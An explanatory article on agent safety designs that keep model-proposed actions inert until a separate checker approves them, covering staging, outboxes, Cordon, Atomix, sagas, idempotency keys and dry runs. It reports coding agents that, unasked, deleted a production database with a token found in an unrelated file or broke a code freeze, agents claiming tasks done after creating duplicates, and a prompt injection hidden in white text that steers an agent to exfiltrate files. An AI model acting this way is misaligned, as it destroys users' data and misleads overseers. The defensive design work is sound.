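# Agent actions that stay inert until an independent check arms them

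## What it means for an agent's action to be inert

An AI agent is a program in which a language model produces text and the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as file edits, messages, payments or commands to other computers. In most agents this happens immediately, but some developers treat the model's output as only a proposal. The proposal is inert, meaning it has no effect until something other than the agent activates, or arms, it. A separate component called the checker decides whether the proposal may take effect, and the proposal gets the permission, signature or commit it needs only if the checker approves it.

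Most of the ideas behind such designs are old, and some come from work on shared military computers in the early 1970s. The newer part is the program being controlled, which generates each step as it runs and might not follow the rules in its instructions.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account that weekend, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in a test environment. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, which nobody had asked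 it to do. It used an API token, a string that a service accepts as proof of authority, that it had found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds, with no confirmation step.

The two companies disagree about some details. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments, and that the backups vanished because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that narrower tokens did exist, though the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway did recover the data, as Crane confirmed in an April 27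 post that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Both companies agree that Railway's API received a valid token and a deletion request and ran it immediately, with no way to undo it.

The agent had been given written rules against this sort of action. Asked afterwards for an explanation, it quoted one of them, a ban on destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requests them (git is software that programmers use to track versions of their code). This apparent confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns, without truly understanding what their actions lead to. The evidence for the rule itself is better, because Crane says it matches Cursor's documented instructions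 and the project's own. But the rule mentions git commands, and the request that deleted the database went to a cloud provider's API, so an agent that read the rule very literally could have obeyed it and still made that request.

### From text to effect

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. The agent's software builds that sequence by joining the developer's instructions, the user's request and any material the agent has fetched so far. The instructions include a list of tools, each with a name and some fields to fill in. When the model outputs a tool's name and values for its fields in the agreed format, the surrounding program, called the harness, recognizes that passage as a tool call.

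Up to this point nothing outside the harness has changed, because the call is only text in the harness's memory. The harness then runs the function that matches the tool's name. The function sends a request with a credential to a service, which checks the credential and carries out the request. The harness adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues.

Every tool call is inert for an instant, between the moment the harness recognizes it and the moment the harness runs it. In a bare harness, nothing has to happen in that interval. Many harnesses can pause there and show the user a prompt, but *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, points out how little such prompts cover. Nobody is there to answer a prompt when a job runs unattended, and the harness's permission rules never apply when a developer's own program calls an outside service directly. A tool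 that runs arbitrary shell commands leaves even more uncovered, since a command can use any key on the disk.

An instruction such as "ask first" enters this process at the beginning, as more tokens in the sequence. It can make an unannounced deletion much less likely, but neither the harness nor the remote service checks it later. If the model still emits the call, the call runs as it would have without the instruction. As Crane writes, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." The UT Austin slides describe a similar, earlier case from July 2025, in which an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive change against a live database during a code freeze that its user had repeatedly ordered. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credential gave it access to both the test and live systems.

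A simple test of whether an action is inert is to suppose that the model emits the worst text it could, and trace what changes in the world. A confirmation box does not make an action inert if the agent can fill it in. Crane complains that Railway's API never required the caller to type DELETE, but the first remedy in the same post is rightly stricter. It requires a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message or email.

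### Prompt injection

As models get better at following instructions, they may make fewer honest mistakes, although Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for the most capable model Anthropic sold. That improvement is a much weaker safeguard when somebody is trying to mislead the agent. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that steers it as if it were an instruction. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give the example of a researcher who asks an agent to summarize several papers, one of them written by an attacker who hid a few lines in white text on a white background. The researcher cannot see those lines, but the agent's software reads them with the rest, and they direct the agent to open sensitive files and send them out before it finishes the summary.

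The weakness arises because instructions and fetched material are put in the same sequence and pass through the same computation. The markers meant to distinguish them are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them. Older systems avoid this guesswork. A processor looks up whether a region of memory may hold executable code instead of judging by the bytes in it, and a well-built database query sends the command and the user's values through separate channels.

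Bhattarai and Vu state this as a theorem. If a system decides what counts as a command only from the content of the text, then some text has a nonzero probability of making it treat an attacker's words as a trusted instruction. Taken literally, this is a weak conclusion, because a model that samples its words gives almost any output some tiny probability. It matters because the attacker chooses the text and can keep trying. Bhattarai and Vu give no success rate, and they say training can lower it in practice, but their argument rules out any guarantee that rests on training alone.

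### Five parts and one invoice

Suppose an agent works in a company's accounts department. Invoice 118, for $4,800, arrives by email, and the agent proposes to pay it to the supplier's account. In an inert design, the payment passes through five parts.

The **proposer** is the model with its harness. It outputs a structured request that specifies the operation, the invoice, the amount and the receiving account. The proposer cannot move money.

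The harness saves the request as a **staged record**, here a row in a table of pending payments. Staging means recording an intended effect without carrying it out. While the payment is only a row, anyone in the department can correct or delete it without consequence. If a task has several effects, the harness can stage all of them until the whole task passes the check.

The **checker** decides whether the payment may go ahead. It can be a set of fixed rules, another model or a person. It usually has several questions to settle, and the UT Austin slides separate four. For this invoice, they are whether the program can interpret the fields, whether invoice 118 and the supplier exist, whether this agent may request a payment of this kind, and whether a human has accepted this exact effect, a payment of 4,800 dollars to this account. A well-formed request can still fail on the third or fourth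 question.

The **arming credential** here is the key that signs payment orders. A payment service outside the agent's reach holds the key and signs only records that the checker has passed. The **sink** is the last component an action goes through, the one that makes its effect lasting or visible outside. Here it is the bank's payment interface. Once the bank accepts the signed order, the payment has committed, and the company can only ask for its money back.

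At PocketOS, the Cursor agent was the proposer and Railway's deletion function was the sink. The request was not staged, and the only check was that the token was valid. The most damaging flaw was that the agent could read the file containing the arming credential, which let it arm its own proposal.

Railway has since changed its API so that customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion before it becomes final. This would probably have let PocketOS undo its deletion. It is still weaker than inertness, because the deletion goes through unless somebody objects in time. Railway's dashboard comes closer. It collects changes to a project into a list, and none of them takes effect until someone presses the deploy button. But the changes are inert only if the agent cannot press the button itself.

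Few people would want a human to approve everything an agent does. The UT Austin slides sort effects by how serious and how reversible they are. Reading files and running tests happen automatically, while a draft that colleagues will see requires a notification. Sending email, publishing grades or deploying software requires a person to approve the exact effect, and deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure. Paying invoice 118 requires at least the same approval as sending email or publishing grades.

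### The older rules behind the design

In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force had to deal with a similar kind of distrust. People with different security clearances needed to share one computer, and any of them might write a program to get at data they had no right to see. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a **reference monitor**, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user's programs may do. The mechanism that does the comparing has to meet three requirements:

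- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that could alter it could also grant itself access.
- It must run every time. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works.

In agent designs, the model takes the place of the suspect program and the checker takes the place of the monitor. The third requirement is hard to meet when the checker is a language model, because nobody can test one completely. Anderson also assumed that the system had correctly identified its users. Railway's API had only the token to check, and the token was genuine.

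Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, two of which matter here. **Fail-safe defaults** means that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this because a gap in a list of permissions blocks a legitimate request and someone complains, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions lets a forbidden action through and nobody may notice. PocketOS's ban on destructive git commands was a list of prohibitions, and its wording did not cover the request to Railway.

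**Complete mediation** means that every access to every object goes through the check, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder warn about systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An agent has the same problem when it acts on an outdated approval.

The last of the older ideas, **separation of duty**, comes from business. David Clark and David Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), describe how companies divide an operation into parts and give each part to a different person, so that a thief needs accomplices. When a company buys something, one person authorizes the order, others record the arrival of the goods and of the invoice, and another authorizes the payment, which should go ahead only if the earlier steps are in order. Saltzer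 and Schroeder had made much the same case using the example of a two-key lock, which no single accident or deception can open. For an agent, the equivalent is that whatever proposes a payment must not be able to approve it.

### What inertness promises

An agent's action is inert if it has no effect until it is approved. Bhattarai and Vu state a formal version of this guarantee. The model may only propose actions from a finite set, and a function σ takes the action, its parameters and the context (who is asking, in which session) and returns "allow" or "deny". If σ is deterministic, is not a language model and checks every action before it runs, then no sequence of model outputs can bring about an action that σ denies. This follows almost directly from the conditions, but they are hard to meet in a real system, where some of an agent's outputs may take effect without reaching σ.

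An action that stays inert until it is approved can still do harm afterward. Bhattarai and Vu likewise note that someone with permission to send email can still send harmful email. Suppose that invoice 118 is a forgery, or that hidden text in the message has led the agent to put a thief's account number in the request. The payment stays inert until the checker reviews it. If the checker compares the account number only with the one on the forged invoice, the two will match, and the company will lose 4,800 dollars even though every part of the design worked as intended. If it compares the number with the company's own supplier records, it will probably catch the fraud. The protection therefore depends a good deal on whether the checker has a source of facts that the proposer cannot influence.

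A checker also doesn't help when the agent fails to act. It can only judge the proposals it receives, so if the agent overlooks a genuine invoice, the supplier goes unpaid.

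## Holding a task's effects in a queue until the whole task is checked

Invoice 118 involves one payment, which a checker can judge without looking at anything else the agent did. Many tasks have several effects, and the harm may come from how they combine. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses an outage by reading an application's logs, which contain an API key. The agent then runs commands to summarize the errors, writes a note about the fix, and prepares a Slack message for the on-call engineers. Each step is a normal part of the job, but if the summary includes the key, the message will show it to everyone in the channel.

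A checker that reviews one call at a time would probably allow all of this. When the agent asks to read the logs, nothing has leaked yet. When it asks to send the message, the checker sees only the message text. It can search the text for strings that look like keys, which catches a word-for-word copy but may miss a key that the agent has reformatted or encoded.

Chen and colleagues state the problem formally. Let H be the full history of a task, and π_M(H) the part of it that a checking mechanism M can inspect. If H is harmful, H′ is harmless and π_M(H) = π_M(H′), then M has no basis for blocking one and allowing the other. Suppose the Slack message reads "job 7f3a91 failed at 02:14". The string "7f3a91" could be a job number in one task and a piece of the key in another. A more capable checker reading the same message would do no better, because the difference is in the logs.

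### How Cordon handles a task

Cordon is a program that sits between an agent's harness and its tools. It intercepts each tool call before it runs and assigns it to a transaction that covers the whole task. The term comes from databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.

When the agent edits a local file, Cordon stores the new version in a shadow copy and leaves the real file alone. If the agent reads the file again, it gets the edited version, so it can build on its own work. Shell commands can change files not named in the tool call, so Cordon copies the working folder, adds the task's earlier edits, and runs the command in the copy, with network access off by default. It then compares the folder before and after.

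Outward actions go into an outbox, a list of messages and requests that Cordon has not yet sent. Each entry records the destination, the content, whether the agent has permission to send it, and whether it has gone out.

Cordon also records the data's lineage as a graph showing which results came from earlier ones. It labels each file, command output or summary and adds a link whenever a later step uses it. Because the links track dependence rather than matching text, a summary of a log that contains a secret counts as derived from the secret, even if the secret no longer appears in the summary.

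When the task is ready to finish, Cordon validates it as a whole. It compares the staged changes, the outbox and the lineage with the constraints Cₜ = (Iₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ), where I is what the user wants, A is what the agent has authority to do and P is the system's policy. The subscript t means that the constraints are those in force at that moment, so an approval that has expired in the meantime no longer counts. The rule for committing a transaction T is:

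commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here E stands for the outward effects, and W and D for the files that the task wrote and deleted. Cordon may commit only if the task passes validation, none of its outward effects has already left, and Cordon can still restore every file the task wrote or deleted. If all three conditions hold, it moves the shadow files into the real workspace and sends the approved outbox entries. Otherwise it discards the shadow files and cancels the entries.

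The formula is a one-way implication, so a task must meet these conditions to commit, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that the task is harmless. Nearly all the difficulty is in valid(T, Cₜ), which depends on the policy someone has written.

In the outage example, the log enters the graph as a result that contains a secret. The graph links the log to the summary and the summary to the Slack message. The note about the fix is in the shadow copy, and the message is in the outbox. At validation, Cordon follows these links and finds that the message could carry the secret into a chat channel. Unless the agent has authority to send such material there, the transaction is invalid and the message is not sent.

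This protection also blocks harmless messages. A summary that contains nothing more sensitive than "the payment server ran out of memory" follows the same path from log to message, so the engineers don't hear about the outage unless someone authorizes the message or clears the summary.

The lineage is also unreliable where data passes through the model, because after a model has read twenty files, an outside program can't establish which of them influenced a particular sentence. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) concede this for their own system, a monitor at the edge of the virtual machine in which an agent runs. It cannot trace a value that the agent deliberately disguises, so their claims about tracing assume that the agent doesn't do so. A cautious designer could treat everything the model writes after reading a secret as derived from it, but this would cause still more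 false alarms.

### The test on 45 workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, built by combining nine categories of existing defense with five kinds of risk. The risks were changes to sensitive files, the same changes made through a command, secrets in outgoing messages, data derived from secrets and sent out through a command, and mass deletions. Without protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Adapters modeled on existing defenses, such as guards on prompts, sandbox policies and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 cases before commit, missed 26, and detected five only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

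In one case, a cleanup command deleted many files, all inside a folder that the agent was allowed to change. A sandbox would permit that, since the command never left the folder. Cordon ran the command in the shadow copy, counted the deletions, and discarded them because they exceeded a limit in the policy. The rule was simple, but the deletions couldn't be counted until the command had run, and staging allowed it to run without affecting the real files.

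The perfect score is weak evidence of how often Cordon would stop harm in practice. Chen and colleagues built the cases themselves, around risks that a check on the whole task is designed to catch. They also built the adapters, so the figure of 14 applies to their versions of the rival defenses and may not match the results of a well-configured product. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in one commercial agent system. Even if the cases were a random sample of real risks, 45 successes out of 45 would fit a miss rate of up to about 8%. The test better supports the narrower claim that harm can be spread across several calls in ways that single-call checks miss.

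A system that blocked everything would also score 45 out of 45, so Cordon's effect on ordinary work matters too. Cordon did not measurably lower the agent's scores on subsets of two standard benchmarks. The score went from 87.5% to 90% on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and stayed at 100% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks.

An unprotected run took 25.6 seconds on average. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when the reviewer approved every request and 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected them. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, runs with Cordon were 25–28% shorter than unprotected ones. All of these workflows were risky, and much of the reduction came from stopping them early, which would not happen in harmless work. The share of running time spent on Cordon's own operations, about 22–23% excluding the approval wait, is a better measure of its overhead.

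In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon discarded the staged changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly every time. Restoring the files with Git took 11 milliseconds but left a median of 73 differences, because Git ignores files that it isn't tracking. The agent couldn't continue in any of those runs. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and failed where the agent had changed file permissions. Cordon is fast at this step partly because of work it does beforehand, and it took longer overall. Failing, rolling back and checking that the task could resume took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100–111 with Git.

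These figures apply only to changes that Cordon can observe, and a tool that alters something through an unsupported channel escapes the shadow copy.

### Undoing, delaying and compensating

Cordon can throw away a shadow file or cancel a waiting message, but it can't recall a message that has gone out. Designers of such systems therefore have to sort effects by what is possible if the task fails:

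| Kind of effect | Example | During the task | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Editing a local file | Happens in a copy | Discard the copy |
| Can be delayed | Sending an email | Waits in the outbox | Cancel it |
| Can only be compensated | Booking a flight when the agent needs the confirmation | Happens immediately | Cancel the booking and pay any fee |

An action can move from one row to another. For example, the payment of invoice 118 starts in the second row and moves to the third once the bank executes it.

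Database designers faced a version of this problem when one transaction involved several databases, and their standard solution is two-phase commit. In the first phase, a coordinator asks every database whether it can commit. Each one does the work provisionally, saves enough information to either finish or undo it, and answers yes or no. Once a database has answered yes, it may not abort on its own. In the second phase, the coordinator tells all of them to commit if every answer was yes, and to abort otherwise.

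This works only if every participant supports the first phase. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that ordinary web services, mail servers and file operations do not. A mail server, for example, can't be asked to guarantee that it could send a message but not send it yet. The method also works poorly for long tasks. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that long transactions can severely slow a busy system or set off chains of rollbacks. An agent may spend minutes on a task, and everyone else who needed the same records would have to wait.

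In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative, the saga, which divides a long transaction into small ones that commit immediately, each paired with a compensating step. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) writes it as {T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁}, where Cᵢ compensates for Tᵢ. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then fails to get a car, it cancels the hotel first and then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

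A saga gives up the main guarantee of inertness because its steps take effect before anyone has checked the whole task. Compensation may also be incomplete. The airline may keep a fee, and a person who has read an email can't unread it. Sun, Wang and Li (2026) accept a similar limit in *Agentic Transaction*, where they adapt the database guarantees to agents. If a task fails, their definition guarantees reversal or compensation only for recoverable effects.

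Compensation also depends on identifying the right compensating step. Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, logs every tool call and, if the task can't recover from a failure, runs the compensating calls in reverse order. Developers can declare that "cancel flight" compensates for "book flight", or RAC can ask a language model to identify the pairs. If RAC finds no compensating call for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is the wrong default for an inert design, because the tools without a compensating call include the irreversible ones. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would suggest holding calls to those tools until the commit.

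The evidence for automatic compensation is still thin. In one test, Perera and colleagues asked an agent to book flights for three people and rigged the third booking to fail, so that the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none of three with GPT-5.4. The same agent without RAC failed every time with both models.

### Atomix and the timing of release

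Cordon checks whether a task as a whole is acceptable. When several agents work at the same time, a system must also determine when a staged effect is safe to release, because another agent's unfinished work might still invalidate it. Mohammadi and colleagues' Atomix system addresses this problem.

Suppose one agent is canceling a customer's order while a second agent is changing the order's delivery address and preparing an email to confirm the change. The second agent read the order while it was still active, and finishes first. If the second agent's changes take effect immediately, the customer gets a confirmation for an order that is about to be canceled.

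Atomix gives each transaction a number, called an epoch, that fixes its place in the sequence. Say the cancellation is 5 and the address change is 6. Each resource, here the order, has a frontier, which marks how far the earlier work on it has been settled. A separate program called the orchestrator may move the order's frontier to 6 only after every transaction with a lower number that touches the order has committed or aborted. Atomix also seals a transaction before it can commit, so that no more reads or effects can join it. A sealed transaction T may then commit only if

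frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in R(T)

where R(T) is the set of resources that T read or may change, and e(T) is the highest epoch among its recorded reads and effects. The address change therefore waits for the cancellation. When the cancellation commits, the order gets a new version number, and Atomix notices that the second agent read an old version. It aborts the address change and has the agent try again with current information. The email never leaves.

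Atomix holds emails and other irreversible actions until the transaction commits, along with any local writes it can buffer. But it runs reversible outside actions, such as refundable hotel bookings, immediately and compensates for them if the transaction aborts. The hotel has a real booking in the meantime, so these actions are not inert, and this part of Atomix is a saga.

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues made tool calls fail at random while GPT-4.1 worked on retail tasks from τ-bench. Some calls failed before doing anything, and others took effect but returned an error. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without leaving duplicates or unfinished compensation behind. These are four of the eight designs they compared:

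| Design | Clean success, no faults | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Saga compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

The column without faults covers only ten tasks per design, while the others cover 30, which is probably why Atomix appears to do better with some faults than with none. Its lead over checkpoint and replay could easily be due to chance, as could its lead in a larger comparison of 114 runs each, where the rates were 59% and 54%. When faults came in bursts instead of independently, Atomix's advantage over no protection shrank to seven percentage points (67% against 60%).

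Atomix and replay differ much more clearly on actions that nobody can undo. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which the agent tried to send an email but the transaction then had to abort. Atomix sent no emails, checkpoint and replay sent 200, saga compensation sent 400, and the unprotected agent sent all 500. In 500 matching trials where the email was supposed to go out, every design sent it. Two other designs that hold emails back also sent none of the invalid ones, although they needed more code for each tool. The result therefore seems to come more from the delay itself than from the frontier rule.

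The frontier rule matters more when agents compete. In 100 test runs with four agents working on the same order, Atomix produced no conflicting writes. Locking the order only during each call left about five conflicts per run, because one agent could change the order between another's read and write. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but it made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

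All of this relies on information that developers supply. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabeled emails as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid ones. When they made the orchestrator move a frontier too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order. The frontier rule also doesn't check whether an action is a good idea. Atomix committed all 22 transactions that had invalid content, and it blocked them all once the researchers added a content check before commit. So a system with several agents needs both a timing rule and a checker.

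### When the agent needs a real reply

A queue works best when the agent can continue without knowing the action's result. Hempel and colleagues sort effects by this criterion. KAIROS can stage a file change in a copy. If a request would only report success, KAIROS can hold it and give the agent a stand-in reply, so the agent continues as if it had gone through. If the agent needs the real answer, as when fetching a web page, KAIROS has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

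Letting an agent continue while an action waits can give the checker better evidence. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that is setting up a software project by following a guide from the internet. The guide tells it to install a hook, a small script that Git runs automatically whenever someone commits code. Many projects use hooks, so refusing all of them would break legitimate work. KAIROS stages the hook and lets the agent continue. When the agent later commits code in the staged environment, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and the language model or person that decides held cases now has a good reason to discard the hook.

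On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, agents under KAIROS completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. Under a strict version that refused every action it could not approve under the policy, they completed 42.7%, and attackers succeeded about as often. Holding uncertain actions for a later decision therefore let agents complete about twice as many tasks, though the result also depends on how well a model judged the held actions.

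Stand-in replies can mislead an agent. One that receives "queued" for an email may tell the user that the email has been sent. If the checker later refuses the action, anything the agent did on the assumption that it had succeeded may also be wrong. Some replies can't be faked at all. If an agent has to record the bank's reference number for invoice 118 in the company's accounts, it needs the real reply, because the number doesn't exist until the bank has accepted the payment.

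A designer has a few ways around this. The system can execute the action early and rely on compensation, as Atomix does with bookings, or it can require the checker to decide on the evidence available so far. It can also end the transaction there and begin another after the reply arrives, but then the checker has to approve the first half before seeing the second.

Systems that run tool calls early to save time face the same choice. In *SPECMEM* (2026), a fast predictor guesses the agent's next call, and the system runs it before confirming the guess. Each tool carries a flag that permits this only if the tool is read-only or its effects can be buffered or compensated. Irreversible calls wait for confirmation, even when the guess is right. Treating compensatable calls as safe is questionable, since a charge that the company refunds a minute later has still appeared on the customer's card.

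### Timeouts, duplicates and crashes

Suppose the checker has approved invoice 118 and the system sends the payment order to the bank, but no reply arrives. The bank may never have received the order, or it may have paid but its reply was lost. Sending the order again could pay the supplier twice, and giving up could leave the supplier unpaid.

An obvious remedy for duplicates is to check the account before retrying. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that does this automatically. They tested it in a simulator on two tasks, with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% in a task that included sending a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% in a task that recorded invoices, but 20% is still too high for payments.

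Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone can't guarantee that an invoice is paid on time and only once. Suppose the bank either never received the payment order or will execute it in ten minutes. Until then, the account looks the same in both cases. Any policy that reliably gets the invoice paid within five minutes in the first case must resend the order within that time. It has the same information in the second case, so it resends there too, and the bank pays twice. The argument makes no assumption about who follows the policy, so it applies equally to a person, an outbox program or a language model.

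Waiting helps if the bank guarantees that an order will either go through or expire within a known time, but few services document such a limit. A more general solution is an **idempotency key**, a label that the sender attaches to a request. A service that supports these keys executes the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The system can resend the payment order with the same key until it gets a reply.

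Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated episodes with lost replies, delayed requests and similar faults. When a reply got lost, the six strongest models created duplicates in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. They created duplicates in 56% of episodes when the original request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. Li then changed the simulated services to accept an idempotency key for every write. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

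Some protective software made errors more common. A layer that silently resent failed requests reduced the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Another layer sent the model a notice that the layer would verify an action before any retry. With GPT-6 Sol, this raised duplicates of delayed requests from 50% to 71%, apparently because the model stopped asking the human operator for help. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a user would have no reason to look for the duplicate.

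Nearly all the duplicates that remained after Li introduced keys came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt. This suggests the model shouldn't manage keys at all. Mansoor and colleagues compute each key from the agent, the type of action, its content and a time interval. Two separate payments of the same amount to the same supplier in one interval could then get the same key, and the bank would execute only one. It is safer to create the key once, when the action enters the outbox, and keep it with that entry. Cordon's outbox stores a key with every entry.

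A crash in the middle of a commit creates the same uncertainty. Before Cordon changes any real files, it writes a manifest that lists the staged changes and the effects it is about to release. After a restart, it compares the manifest with the files. If they match, it finishes the commit, and if not, it rolls the files back. If the crash happened while a command was running, Cordon leaves the decision to a person, because it can't determine how far the command got. If an outward action may already have gone out, Cordon resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

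Mohammadi and colleagues killed Atomix at four points around an effect, 50 times at each point. They found no duplicates, but the effect was lost in every trial where the crash came before it had run. Losing an action is usually better than repeating it, but somebody still has to notice that the supplier is waiting for payment. The test covered only a single process on one machine.

Keys don't make two outside services commit together, either. If a task has to pay an invoice and email the supplier, Atomix releases one action after the other. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, Atomix stops, records which action went out and which did not, and leaves the rest to the operator.

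## Dry runs and trials on a copy

Holding an action in a queue gives a checker time to judge it, but the checker may still not know what the action would do. For example, a command that deletes inactive customers could remove ten records or ten million, and its wording doesn't show which. A dry run executes the command in a way that reports what would change without changing the real system.

Engineers use "dry run" to mean three things. Suppose an agent proposes to make the phone number compulsory in a table of customers. A printed plan shows that the agent intends to alter that column. If the real server validates the request without storing it, the checker also learns that the column exists and that the agent has permission to alter it. A full run on a copy of the database might show that 300 customers have no phone number, so the change would fail. Each method gives better evidence than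 the one before it and usually takes more time and computing resources.

### Terraform's saved plan

Terraform is a HashiCorp tool for managing servers, networks and other cloud resources. Its users write configuration files that describe the resources they want, and Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of the resources it manages. The plan command compares the two and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. By default it first checks the current condition of each resource with the cloud provider. KodeKloud, a training company, warns in its course notes that skipping this step can produce a misleading plan.

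According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, a user can save the plan to a file and apply it later, even on another machine, and Terraform will perform only the changes in the file. An answer in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains how Terraform detects an outdated plan. Every version of the state has a lineage, an identifier shared by all versions in a series, and a serial, a number that increases with each version. Terraform copies both into the plan file. When someone applies the file, Terraform fetches the latest state and compares its lineage and serial with those in the file.

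Suppose Terraform makes a plan to enlarge one server when the state's serial is 41, and a reviewer approves it. If a colleague applies a different change first, the serial becomes 42 and Terraform rejects the plan as stale. This can block harmless plans. The user who started the forum thread ran two workflows at once and found that a plan could count as stale even though the state's content had not changed. The comparison can also miss real changes, because it covers only Terraform's own record. If the colleague alters the server on the cloud provider's website, the serial stays at 41 and the plan still passes.

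The reviewed plan determines what the real run does only if somebody applies that exact file. Without a file, Terraform's apply command computes a new plan, which may differ from the one the reviewer saw, and asks the user to approve it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* lists an option that skips this approval. With a saved file, Terraform applies the plan without asking, a workflow that HashiCorp's *Command: apply* describes as mainly intended for automation. An agent that can run the apply command can therefore arm its own plan. It is safer for the agent to write only the configuration, and for a separate service to make the plan, keep the file and apply it after the review.

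### Kubernetes' server-side dry run

Kubernetes runs software across a cluster of machines. Users send requests to its API server to create or change objects, such as a description of a program and the number of copies to run. The server stores these objects, and programs called controllers then start or stop software until the cluster matches them.

Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the dry run, describes two modes. In client mode, the command-line tool prints the object it would send but sends nothing. In server mode, the tool sends the request to the real API server, which does everything except store the result. The server fills in default values, merges the change with any existing object and runs its admission controllers, which are plug-ins that can alter or reject a request. It then returns the object it would have stored, or the error the real request would have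 caused.

Since the server stores nothing, the controllers have nothing to act on. According to the documentation for Knative, an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, a dry run starts no programs and contacts no outside systems. A service whose software image doesn't exist could therefore pass. Dry runs also don't build on each other. If a task creates a namespace (a named section of the cluster) and then puts a program in it, the dry run of the second step fails because the namespace doesn't exist. Cordon's shadow copy avoids this problem by showing the agent its own earlier changes.

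A Kubernetes dry run is also less tightly linked to the later real request than a Terraform plan is. It produces no file to apply, so the client has to send the request again without the dry-run setting. The client can include the object's resource version, a value that changes whenever the object does, and the server will then reject an update based on an old version. This detects changes that others have made to the object, but not a client that tests one request and sends another. Comparing the dry run's result with the final object won't reliably detect that either, because some values, including identifiers, creation times and assigned network addresses, will probably differ, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

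An agent also needs the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so if it can test a deletion, it can carry one out by changing one parameter. It could even do so by mistake, because according to Kubernetes, a request that names the dry-run parameter but gives it no value is a real request. To keep the action inert, a separate service should hold the credential, set the parameter and pass only the result to the agent.

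### Running the change on a copy

A trial on a copy can run the whole change, including the parts that a validating server leaves out. Copying a large database takes a lot of time and disk space, so some tools use thin clones, which share the original's data and store only what the trial changes. In *Postgres.AI Bot. Towards LLM OS for Postgres*, Samokhvalov (2024), who heads PostgresAI, a company that sells tools for the Postgres database, described an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo that used thin clones to check database commands and see how the database would execute them. By July 2025 the company was offering a separate clone for every proposed code change.

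Testing commands on a clone doesn't by itself ensure that the same commands run later on the real database. The commands have to run again there, so another component must store the exact commands from the trial and run only those.

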